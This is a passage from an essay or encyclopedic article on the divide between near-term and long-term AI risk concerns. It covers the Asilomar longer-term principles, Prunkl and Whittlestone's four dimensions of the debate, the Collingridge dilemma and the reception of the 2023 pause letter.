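Defenders start with how much could be lost. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, cite the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that prioritised risks from advanced AI because, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. They also point out that preparation becomes more urgent if progress may be fast or sudden.

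Lead time also matters. If a reliable method of control takes ten years to develop and the dangerous system might arrive in twelve, work has to begin within two years, even if the system will probably take much longer, because waiting for certainty would use up the time needed to prepare.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he worried about advanced AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody could work on the problem productively yet. This was a reasonable objection in 2015, but the IEEE committee answered much of it a year later by listing things that laboratories could already do.

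Héder raises a harder objection, citing historical studies of risky technologies in which the dangers people debated beforehand did not resemble those that later appeared. If that pattern holds, rules written in 2017 for superintelligence would probably guard against the wrong dangers. He also thought in 2020 that the transformation that guidelines prepared for might be generations away. AI researchers' forecasts have since moved earlier, but the record of predicting a technology's dangers is still poor.

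He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too established to change easily. Critics can use the dilemma to argue against detailed rules for machines that do not exist, and defenders can use it to argue against waiting.

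Principle 21 is fairly easy to defend because it relies on very little prediction. It ties effort to expected impact, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could accept it and still favour modest spending. Principle 22 depends more on a particular forecast, since it singles out one route to danger. Neither principle answers the complaint that long-term risks draw attention away from present harms, but only 5 of the 23 Asilomar principles concern longer-term issues, and the other 18 leave room for present harms.

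### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

The dispute was already a recognised division by the time the first mapping studies appeared. Prunkl and Whittlestone report that in 2018 Seth Baum described two factions, "presentists" and "futurists", and proposed reconciling them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2019 of "two seemingly separate communities" and wanted to connect them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think that the words "near-term" and "long-term" are themselves part of the problem, because people use them for four different things:

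- Capabilities: does the concern involve today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the issue?
- Extremity: how large could the effects be?

Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, present-day algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of current capabilities. A researcher who works on that does not fit neatly into either camp, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that such questions get too little attention as a result.

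Asilomar's heading "Longer-term Issues" mixes the dimensions in the same way. Going by subject, these seem to be the ones that set each principle apart:

| Asilomar principle | Main dimension |
|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | Capabilities, certainty |
| 20, Importance | Capabilities, extremity |
| 21, Risks | Extremity |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Capabilities |
| 23, Common Good | Capabilities |

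Principle 21 stands out because it applies to AI systems in general and gives no date. A mapping study with a single label for long-term concerns would group it with the others, as Corrêa and colleagues' definition does. Four separate labels would show that the size of the harm sets it apart, and would let researchers count documents that express concern about extreme harm from existing systems.

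Clearer terms would remove some misunderstandings, but Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that real disagreements would remain. Some are empirical, such as how fast AI will progress, and others are moral. For example, someone who believes that helping the worst-off comes first has a reason to work on present injustice regardless of the forecasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state such beliefs openly and to learn what motivates the other side. In the 2025 survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried, which suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to the divide, though the survey cannot show how much.

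The division was still there in 2023. Blue and Hogan note that the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause of at least six months quoted principle 20 and called the Asilomar principles widely endorsed. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that the letter gained more than 30,000 signatures, drew deeply felt criticism from many people in AI policy, and revealed a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between those most concerned about AI's existing harms and those most concerned about future risks. Yet the letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, a question that matters to both groups. Like the Asilomar principles, it included both kinds of concern, but this was evidently not enough to bring the groups together.
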